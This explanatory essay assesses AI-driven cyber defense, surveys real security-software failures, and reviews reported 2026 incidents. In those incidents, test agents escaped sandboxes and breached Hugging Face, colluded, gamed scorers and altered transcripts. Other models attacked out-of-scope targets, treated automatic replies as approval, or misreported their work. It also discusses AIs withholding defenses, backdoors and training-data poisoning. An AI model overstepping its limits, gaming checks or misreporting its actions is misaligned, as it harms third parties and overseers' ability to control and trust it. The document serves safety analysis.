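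Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting wolves requires somebody to watch everyone and act against threats before they emerge. He warns that a powerful AI could easily subvert such a top-down defense and turn it "into its offense". The AI would then have a surveillance network to locate its opponents and enforcement agencies to use against them. He has the same worry about building one dominant AI and making sure it is aligned, because if it later became misaligned, nobody would have any countermeasures left.

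Buterin accepts that defenders can become attackers, and he recommends hardening partly for that reason. But he says his defenses would protect more than a few hobbyists only under three conditions. Authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run the world's physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to disable all of those authorities' defenses at once by hacking. And it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition depends on choices over the next few years. Governments might "all depend on Palantir", a large data-analysis company, or combine local systems with open-source technology.

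In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and replied to it passage by passage. He agreed that relying on a single dominant AI was dangerous, but disagreed with the essay's argument about sheep and wolves. He pointed out that society deals with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He also thought people could perhaps tolerate some misaligned AIs, but never the most powerful ones.

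In the discussion under Kokotajlo's repost, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made an objection that applies to hardening. In the scenario, all the defensive technology, including the defenses Buterin proposes, would come from AI, and the best AIs would belong to one coalition. If particular defenses threatened to block their takeover, those AIs "could fail to produce them, or produce poor versions".

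A commenter called Viliam gave an example of a poor version: an AI could invent a deadly virus and then sell filters that stop every virus except that one. This is not very plausible for ordinary air filters, which catch particles mechanically and don't recognize species. It is more plausible for a vaccine, or for a test that compares samples with a list of known viruses, because either could have a gap that only its designer knew about. Demski's objection therefore applies less to simple protection that people understand and installed before AI took over the work than to complicated protection that arrives later.

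Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, extended the worry to tools for verifying that a superintelligence is keeping its side of a deal. He thought that if people asked the superintelligence itself for these tools, the tools would be useless even if they relied on mathematical proof. He expected the superintelligence to exploit bugs in the programs that check proofs, or predictable mistakes in how people understand what a tool does. This prediction is about an extremely capable AI, and it gives little reason to distrust a proof checker that people wrote and examined before such an AI existed.

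Buterin's best reply was that people need not get their defenses from the AI that threatens them. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors. Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival could foil any particular plan of attack, but he doubted that such a rival would exist, because he expected the leading companies to merge with their competitors or drive them out of business. He also feared that a rival six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought a six-month lag was acceptable, since building infrastructure on that scale takes years.

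Demski was not reassured by the prospect of hundreds or thousands of top AI companies, because they would still train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so the systems might have the same faults. The participants disagreed on whether rival AIs would also coordinate against people.

### Would anyone notice the missing defenses?

An AI that wanted to withhold defensive work would have to hide that it was doing so. Davidson thought this was risky for the AI because, if people noticed that it had failed to produce an idea it should have had, they could train it to stop holding back, and the training might even remove its misalignment.

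Davidson proposed a test. Suppose the employees of OpenBrain, the company in the scenario, want better defenses because they don't want to die. They ask their AI for the 50 most promising projects and separately ask human experts for their 50. If the experts have a great idea that the AI missed, this is some evidence that the AI is misaligned, and the company can train against the behavior. Davidson admitted that a company was unlikely to go to so much trouble and that it was unclear how much the test would help, but he was still more optimistic than Kokotajlo.

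Kokotajlo replied with an analogy to OpenAI. Many people don't want a few executives to gain unaccountable power over the world. He thought that if outside experts ranked the ten best ways for OpenAI to prevent this, OpenAI would quite possibly be doing none of them. Yet this doesn't persuade the public that OpenAI is malicious, because people disagree about what it ought to be doing. In the same way, the AIs could fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop the AIs themselves. Some employees would become suspicious, but they couldn't convince enough of the others.

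Lukas Finnveden questioned the analogy. He argued that a few nonprofit groups might have little effect on OpenAI, but an overwhelming majority of civil society together with the US government would have a substantial one. He thought OpenBrain's power over its own AIs was more like the second case, so the AIs would be under pressure if the whole company wanted strong defenses and ran Davidson's test. Kokotajlo conceded that this would be "a different situation". He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and worried about China, terrorists and competitors, with perhaps a few junior employees who feared the AI.

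By the end, they disagreed less about whether comparison could work than about whether the people in charge would be suspicious enough to use it. That depends partly on institutions, because a company could decide to run comparisons routinely before anyone had reason to suspect the AI. Nobody would then have to convince others that its motives were suspect before running one.

The test would still produce ambiguous results, because honest defenders also miss flaws. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge collectively missed 14% of the planted flaws. If an honest patching service missed the same share and a sabotaging one missed 19%, testers would need to plant about 400 flaws to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if the sabotaging service always skipped one kind of flaw and they thought to plant that kind.

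People can only plant flaws they already understand. Davidson's comparison has the same limit, since human experts can only notice that an idea is missing if they can think of it themselves. The comparison should work best while AI defenders are no better than the people checking them, and it will gradually miss more as the defenders improve.

### Good defenders that people don't trust

A well-aligned defender has the opposite problem, because people may not trust it with enough power to do its job. The AI-generated abstract of Byrnes's (2022) essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* lists distrust as one reason good AGIs might fail to stop bad ones. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The abstract also mentions that attackers may have an advantage over defenders and defenders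 may lack resources.

Suppose the patching service reports one evening that an attacker has hidden code in every hospital computer, and asks to replace all the operating systems overnight without the usual tests. Its evidence is too complicated for anyone to check by morning. If the service is trustworthy, refusing lets the attack succeed, but if it has been subverted, agreeing gives the attacker control of every computer. The request would be the same in both cases, so the hospitals can't decide from the request alone.

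According to the abstract, better cybersecurity, global coordination and resilience are unlikely to solve such problems, and the remaining options are extreme. One is to use force to prevent anyone from building AGI. Another is to use friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that people cannot correct them or shut them down. Such a defender could act without permission, even if people distrusted it. It would also be a single point of failure that people had created on purpose, and they could not repair it if they had misjudged its goals.

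The law also limits defensive AIs, which Barten and Martin compare to existing institutions. An AI working as a private security company could protect its clients' servers but would have few legal powers beyond them. An AI police force could act only after somebody had broken a law, and only within its own country. An attacking AI, however, could copy itself onto any server it hacked. Governments could give defenders wider powers to compensate, but Barten and Martin note that the more powerful a defensive AI is, the more its own alignment matters. They also expect a public backlash against any AI that acts outside the law.

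These limits offer some protection against a bad defender. A service that must wait for approval, or that can only work on its clients' machines, is slower to stop an attack but does less damage if it fails. Letting the defender act faster and more widely, as some people want, makes the second step of the argument true.

### How likely is all this?

The argument doesn't give a probability. Calculating one would require estimating how likely each of the four factual steps is, given the ones before it. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 41%. Neither the stories nor the discussion on LessWrong contains data for choosing between these estimates. Both estimates would also describe only how vulnerable the world was, since one of the defenders would still have to fail.

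A country can keep people who know how to patch by hand, require approval for dangerous changes and buy its certification from someone other than its patching service. Each precaution makes one step of the argument less true, but usually costs money or slows the work. Precautions that only partly succeed can still help. Buterin suggests that a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position from trying it.

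People would not necessarily be safer without AI defenders or without hardening. Attackers will have AI whether or not hospitals use it for defense, and hardening would still stop many of them.

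## What has happened when widely trusted security software failed?

The patching service is imaginary, but companies and governments already run security programs that can watch or change almost everything on their machines. Some have failed badly, and their makers or government agencies later published detailed accounts. Although none of the failures began with a bad decision by an AI, they are the closest we have to a track record for AI defenders, because the programs had similar access and often reached customers through the same kind of update.

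### One bad file, millions of crashed computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that looks for signs of attack on its customers' computers. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see programs start and block the dangerous ones. When an ordinary program crashes, the rest of the computer usually keeps working, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole machine. Falcon's kernel component also loads early, to catch malware that launches during startup, so a fault there can crash the machine each time it restarts.

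New versions of Falcon go through long testing and Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules to keep up with new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash of July 19, 2024 to one of these files. In February the company had added a type of rule that could compare 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. For five months this did no harm because every rule accepted any value in the 21st place. Then CrowdStrike released a rule that looked for a particular value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

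CrowdStrike used a separate program, the Content Validator, to check each file before release. It passed this one because it relied on the same definition, which wrongly specified 21 values, so running the check again would not have helped. The 12 automated tests missed the problem too, because none checked for a particular value in the 21st place. CrowdStrike also didn't try the file on a small group of machines first.

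Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. It still disrupted organizations including hospitals and airlines, so a failure can be serious without reaching a large share of the world's computers. Hans de Vries, chief operating officer of the European Union's cybersecurity agency, called the outage a lesson for "the bad guys" because a single mechanism had started all of it, SC Media UK reports.

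The crash was obvious without any monitoring. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by July 24, the number of Windows sensors (computers running Falcon) online was more than 97% of what it had been a week before the update. By July 29 it was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages make the recovery look a little faster than it was, because they include machines that never crashed. If a quarter of the sensors had crashed, 97% online would mean that 12% of the crashed ones were still down after five days.

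The second large outage involved a machine-learning model. Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks on the way. Its bot filter uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. The model needs a list of traits to consider, which Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and sends to every machine on its network. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions added duplicates to the list, which normally had about 60 entries. The duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software that handles customers' traffic failed.

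An automated test detected trouble within about ten minutes, but Cloudflare (2025) acknowledges that its engineers first suspected an enormous attack. Only part of the database had received the change, so each new list might be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. The engineers didn't concentrate on replacing the list until 13:37 UTC, more than two hours after the first errors. At 14:24 they stopped sending out new lists, and by 14:30 an older list had restored most traffic. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

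For parts of that time, most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare security check that was also down. So they would have struggled to switch off the broken filter.

Cloudflare was replacing its traffic software, and the old and new versions failed differently. The new version returned error pages, while the old one kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also turned away real people. If the score had marked everyone as human instead, the filter would have let every bot through without an error page to alert anyone. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on December 5.

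### Attackers who came in through the defender

Security software has to read data from strangers, and a flaw in the code that reads it can let them into the computer. In March 2004, the Witty worm, a program that copied itself between computers without anyone opening a file, used such a flaw in firewalls made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). The routine that caused the problem inspected incoming network traffic and mishandled messages that looked like replies from the chat service ICQ.

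Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, tracked the attack from a large block of unused internet addresses, where any traffic is suspicious. They counted 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for a worm finding victims at random. The attacker must have had a list of targets or already controlled some of them. Most of the vulnerable machines were infected within 45 minutes, and they put the total at 12,000 at most. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a blog post for the security company F-Secure, thought this was probably too low, because many machines would have damaged themselves before they sent anything outsiders could see.

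Each infected machine sent out 20,000 packets, overwrote a random piece of its own hard disk, and repeated the process. After 12 hours, half of the machines had stopped sending packets. Shannon and Moore think this was mainly because the worm had crashed them.

The victims had all been careful enough to install a firewall. ISS had released a repaired version, but it had announced the flaw only the day before the attack, so an owner who waited even one day to update was too late. ISS products were far less common than Microsoft's, which limited the total number of infections but didn't protect the people who used them. According to eWeek, the researcher Nicholas Weaver thought Witty could have spread around the world as fast as Slammer, an earlier worm that infected at least 75,000 computers, if it had attacked a more popular product.

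The SolarWinds attackers corrupted updates to the company's Orion software, so they didn't need a flaw in the product. Many US federal agencies used Orion to monitor their networks. The account in *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, begins in January 2019, when the attackers were already inside SolarWinds' network. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They inserted their code while an automated system was turning Orion's source code into the finished program, so anyone reading the stored source code would have found nothing wrong, as SolarWinds later discovered. The company itself released the corrupted updates from late March to early June 2020, so a customer who checked whether an update came from SolarWinds would have found that it did.

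The malicious code stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation. Nobody found the attack until November 2020, roughly eight months after the first bad update. According to GAO, the security company FireEye detected intruders in its own systems and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised.

Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers could have received a corrupted update. The company estimates that the attackers then broke into fewer than 100 of them, and a White House official told GAO that nine federal agencies were among the victims. SolarWinds has an interest in reporting a low number, but it says estimates by the government and other researchers are consistent with its own.

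In December, Microsoft and other companies seized an internet address that the malware relied on and used it to send a shutdown command, Palo Alto Networks reports. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected Orion systems. But removing a corrupted update doesn't undo everything an intruder has done with it, and more than a year after the discovery, GAO warned that the attackers might still have undetected access. As part of its response, SolarWinds brought in CrowdStrike to investigate, and CrowdStrike installed Falcon, another program with deep access, on SolarWinds' network.

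### The scanner that stole passwords

In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a widely used open-source program that scans other software for known flaws. Many companies run Trivy automatically each time they build their software, often on machines that also hold passwords and keys to their cloud accounts.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how the company twice lost control of Trivy, which it maintains. In late February, attackers exploited a configuration mistake to steal an access token. Aqua discovered this and replaced its credentials on March 1, but missed some. On March 19, the attackers used one of the missed credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool, so a company requesting the same version it had used for years would get the attackers' code. That code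 collected passwords and keys before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

Aqua removed the malicious releases after about three hours, although one altered component remained available for about twelve. The attackers published two more malicious releases on March 22. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had downloaded certain versions from its library between March 19 and 23 that the attackers might have their credentials.

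One victim was the European Commission, which had received the malicious version "through normal software update channels", according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. The attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on March 19. The Commission's security staff noticed five days later, when other monitoring tools detected unusual cloud activity and network traffic. They disabled the stolen key the next day. By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names and email addresses, from systems that served up to 71 clients within the Commission and other EU bodies. A criminal group published the data on March 28.

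The attack also spread through other software. The build process for LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models, automatically installed the malicious scanner while preparing a new release. Attackers then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for only 40 minutes. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* takes its figure from the security company CloudSEK, which says the figure describes exposure and doesn't prove that each organization was broken into. Another company, SOCRadar, thinks most of these organizations were hit earlier, probably through Trivy itself. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites a separate count by the security company Mandiant of more than 1,000 affected online software environments. The total number of victims remains uncertain, but CERT-EU's account of the Commission's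 case is well documented.

### A gap that nobody had noticed

Companies that make synthetic DNA use filters to check orders for dangerous genes. Wittmann and colleagues' *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes synthesis as a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical instructions for making a protein. Their 2025 *Science* study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether the filters would recognize dangerous proteins that an AI had redesigned.

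Before developers updated the filters, thousands of the redesigned sequences got past them. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that more than 75,000 sequences were tested. The updated filters still missed a small fraction. Even 1% of 75,000 would be 750 sequences, although a missed sequence is dangerous only if the protein still works.

The filters were processing orders as usual, with no crash or break-in, and customers had no way to see the weakness. Researchers found it because they went looking for it. It also affected systems that DNA companies use around the world, so several defensive systems can share a weakness even if they are not copies of one program.

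### What the failures had in common

The crashes and break-ins became serious partly because the software had privileged access. Falcon could crash Windows because it ran in the kernel. Trivy needed only to read code and report flaws, but it ran where it could reach valuable keys. The harm to the Commission depended on what its key gave access to, which was far more than a scanner needs.

Three of the failures spread through automatic updates. Cloudflare's machines and Falcon customers' computers received the bad files without anyone having to approve them, and LiteLLM's build system fetched the malicious version of the Trivy scanner without anyone choosing it. Witty's victims, by contrast, were in danger until they installed an update. Someone who waited a month before accepting any update would have avoided the malicious version of Trivy but lost a hard disk to Witty.

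CrowdStrike has since begun releasing rules to a few machines before the rest. That should catch a file that immediately crashes Windows. It would have done much less against the SolarWinds code, which stayed inactive for two weeks, unless the trial release lasted longer than that and somebody was watching for the right signs.

The failures affected many computers quickly because those computers ran identical copies of the same software. A rule that crashes one Windows computer running Falcon will crash the next one too, and a packet that takes over one ISS firewall will work on thousands. Differences between systems helped contain the damage, though only some of those differences were deliberate.

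| Failure | What limited the damage | Was it planned? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Linux and Mac computers did not use the faulty file | No |
| Cloudflare | Engineers had an older list that worked | Partly, since they had to insert it by hand |
| Witty | Relatively few people used ISS firewalls | No |
| SolarWinds | The attackers wanted secrets from a few valuable targets | No |
| SolarWinds | Some Orion servers had no internet access, so the malware could not contact its operators | By some customers |
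| Trivy | Aqua built its commercial version separately and adopted new releases late, after a security review | Yes |

CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that the Linux and Mac versions were unaffected. Aqua sells the commercial product that its claim is about, but CERT-EU and the other accounts of the attack don't contradict the claim. The SolarWinds attackers' restraint is the least reassuring entry because, as GAO points out, they could have used the same access for far more destructive operations.

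Independent monitoring also helped. FireEye found the SolarWinds intruders in its own network, and the Commission's staff detected strange activity in a cloud account without relying on the scanner that had caused it. Palo Alto Networks says its own product blocked an attempt to run an attack tool on one of its Orion servers. This is a vendor praising its own product, but the claim is consistent with the other two cases.

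### Would an AI defender fail in the same way?

These cases support the claim that a shared bug can disable many defenders at once. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare already used AI models, but ordinary software around the models caused the failures. CrowdStrike says the faulty rules were "separate and distinct" from its AI detection, and Cloudflare's model had worked until it received a bad list. An AI patching service would need similar software to deliver its repairs, and that software could fail however good the model was.

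AI could also prevent some of these bugs. Falcon crashed because it tried to read past the end of a list, a type of flaw that automated tools often find. After the crash, CrowdStrike tested the rule type that caused it by fuzzing, one of the methods that teams in the AI Cyber Challenge used. An AI patcher might have found the flaw during the five months when it was present but harmless.

The cases are much weaker evidence about misalignment because none of the defenders had aims of its own. People could delete Falcon's bad file without the software resisting, and Cloudflare's filter accepted an older list within minutes. A misaligned defender might hide the problem, or behave well until the engineers stopped looking. SolarWinds is the closest comparison, since its attackers tested their method months in advance, made their code lie dormant after installation, and stayed hidden inside a trusted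 monitor for most of a year. But the aims were those of people outside the software, and investigators could cut the software off from them by seizing an address. A model with its own aims might have no outside operator to cut off.

Going back to an earlier version might not help either. Cloudflare knew that the previous day's list worked, but a misaligned model might have had its bad tendency since training, and every earlier version might have it too. The tendency would also be harder to repair. Falcon's engineers could identify the missing 21st value and correct it. What a model learns is spread across a vast number of parameters, so there is usually no single line of code to fix. The DNA filters may be a better guide than Falcon here, because their update reduced the gap without closing it.

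The record is also biased toward visible failures, such as the crash of millions of computers, because a blind spot is recorded only if somebody finds it. The SolarWinds compromise might have taken longer to discover if the intruders had not attacked FireEye. Similar failures could remain undiscovered, and their number is hard to estimate from a handful of published investigations.

These cases are also biased toward overstating the risk, because they are famous for being unusually bad, and nobody publishes a post-mortem when Falcon stops an attack and Windows keeps running. Six failures in 22 years therefore don't give a failure rate, and they don't show that customers would have been safer without the software. None of the failures brought down everything that depends on computers. Skilled people could still work without the broken security software, restart machines, replace files and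 disconnect networks.

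## Could AI defenders be misaligned or turned against their users?

Falcon and Trivy had no aims of their own, but an AI defender could pick up unintended harmful tendencies in training. An attacker or a dishonest employee could also plant such tendencies by tampering with the training. Even if a defender has none of these tendencies, someone could manipulate it after release through what it reads, since a patcher has to read strangers' code and a monitor has to read strangers' messages.

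The evidence is strongest for unintended tendencies. It dates mostly from 2026 and concerns the model families that companies sell or lend for defense. Anthropic's Mythos models do the searching in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI gives vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5. In tests in 2026, models from both families attacked organizations that nobody had asked them to attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

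During a test in July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that each require an agent to attack a practice program through one particular flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It had also confined the agents to sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

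According to OpenAI's August report on the incident, the agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server, and from July 8 they found a way to reach the internet. They collected login credentials that were already exposed online. Using these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, they ran code on 41 of its live dataset servers, gained administrator control of one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

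METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 that had been using the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical but would help their "peers". At least one agent refused because it considered the attack malicious.

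OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions to the tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to disqualify answers obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The difference would matter in a patching service, because a patcher that copies a good repair from the internet still closes the flaw, while one that cheats on its own tests leaves the flaw open and reports success.

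The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. METR found altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The alterations were all small trials, and in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. METR could have missed larger alterations. Its researchers relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, could not run the main model themselves, and agreed to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

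Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. In May, agents were already leaving notes for one another and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI realized its own agents had probably done it.

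### How training encouraged it

OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and testing to find out where this behavior came from. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program by observing how a hidden original behaved. The agent gained access to the original, copied it, and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a site that offered no way to set one, so it took control of the machine and changed its clock. Such behavior became more common as training went on.

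The worst behavior occurred on impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one outside it. Work on real software includes impossible tasks too. A patcher might be assigned a flaw that nobody can repair without breaking the program, along with a test that its repair must pass.

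OpenAI says it has dealt with the vast majority of the cheating methods it has seen. It also points out that developers sometimes want a clever shortcut, so the line between acceptable shortcuts and cheating is hard to draw in training. The problem extends beyond one company's models and methods. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

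### Mythos and the imaginary simulation

Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests run without the usual filters. The testers told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

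Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Anthropic later revised that view. Researchers reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the original evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had not been told about the task. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue.

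Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it could attack anyway, because the company shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it discovered that its environment was real, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Biased reasoning would be a serious fault in a defender. A monitor has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether an attack is under way, and a patcher has to judge whether its own repair works. If the patcher favors whichever answer lets it finish the job, its reports will be too optimistic even if it does not intend to deceive.

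### Unrequested attacks in British tests

On July 28, 2026, staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers from a system they were using for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

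In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded, and that vigilant people stopped them when no technical barrier reliably would have. If the maintainer had left approval to an AI reviewer, the result would have depended on whether the fake identities could persuade it.

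In September, AISI published results from a simulation that put no real people at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed systems were in scope. AISI had again switched off the developer's hacking filters, and it warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

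Astra often requested permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the request. A hospital could easily create the same situation by setting up automatic replies to its patching service for when no staff are on duty.

Astra did better in OpenAI's own alignment tests, where it broke safety and security rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one simulation with 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. Socket adds that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. These results are compatible with AISI's, because AISI looked for one kind of attack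 during hacking exercises, while the flags came from many kinds of work.

Astra's rate is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, the imagined patching service would produce about one serious flag a day if it wrote 2,000 repairs a day. Repairing software might be safer or more dangerous than the simulated tasks. OpenAI now treats unauthorized action by the model as one of two ways Astra could cause severe harm through hacking. The other is misuse by malicious people.

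### A model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Inaccurate reports from an AI that patches software would be especially harmful, because its customers rely on them to know which flaws are still open.

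The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", its term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Buyers of AI defenders also want persistence, since a patcher that gives up easily leaves flaws unrepaired. OpenAI did find the problem before release and gave up a planned launch because of it, so at least some of these tendencies can be detected in time.

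### How much do the test conditions explain?

In all of these hacking tests, the testers had switched off filters that ordinary customers' requests pass through. The agents' internet access differed from test to test.

| Test | Developer's hacking filters | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Off | Restricted, until the agents got around the controls |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Off | Open by mistake |
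| AISI, July 2026 | Off | Open on purpose |
| AISI, September 2026 | Off | Simulated |

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found AISI's July results "entirely unsurprising" given that the agents had open internet access and no filters. AISI partly agrees. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

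Security professionals may use models under conditions closer to these tests than ordinary customers do. Anthropic's Red Team tier lets approved organizations ask for working exploits, so its filters must be looser for them than for the public. These customers are also likely to give a model long, difficult tasks on real networks. The main difference is that all the testers in the table asked their models to hack something, whereas a patcher's job is to repair. A model that oversteps during an attack might behave well when asked only to make repairs.

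After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test to measure the effect of its ordinary product settings. It found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which checks an agent's actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. But a service that maintains a whole country's software would give even a rare tendency many chances to appear.

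The strongest models are also getting better at defeating the containment that customers might rely on if a defender misbehaves. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened, simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median at 15.4 hours and $168. The testers had asked for this attack, so it is evidence of ability, not misalignment. They had also disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no security team to respond. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But they began without login credentials for the company's Windows systems, and a patching service would already have those credentials.

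### Tendencies that somebody plants

An attacker who can influence a model's training may not need to break into the finished defender. Developers train language models on large amounts of text and code from the internet, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment on how much harmful material an attacker would need. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid documents in the training data that taught the models to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

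About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker therefore did not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison. UK AISI concluded that these attacks may be easier than people had believed. But the planted behavior was simple and harmless. Teaching a much larger model to overlook one kind of software flaw while otherwise working normally could require more documents or might not work at all.

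Ghanem reviews experiments that are closer to a patcher's work. Schuster and colleagues used a handful of crafted files to make a code-writing model suggest insecure code, and they could target a particular project. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert exploitable bugs only under a certain condition. The model kept doing this after safety training, though Ghanem notes that the preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. Hubinger's team controlled the training themselves, as a dishonest employee might. A patcher with this kind of hidden behavior could pass every test that didn't include the condition.

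Tendencies can also pass between models through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained another copy of the original model on those lists, and it named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A copy trained on numbers from a misaligned model became more likely to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models.

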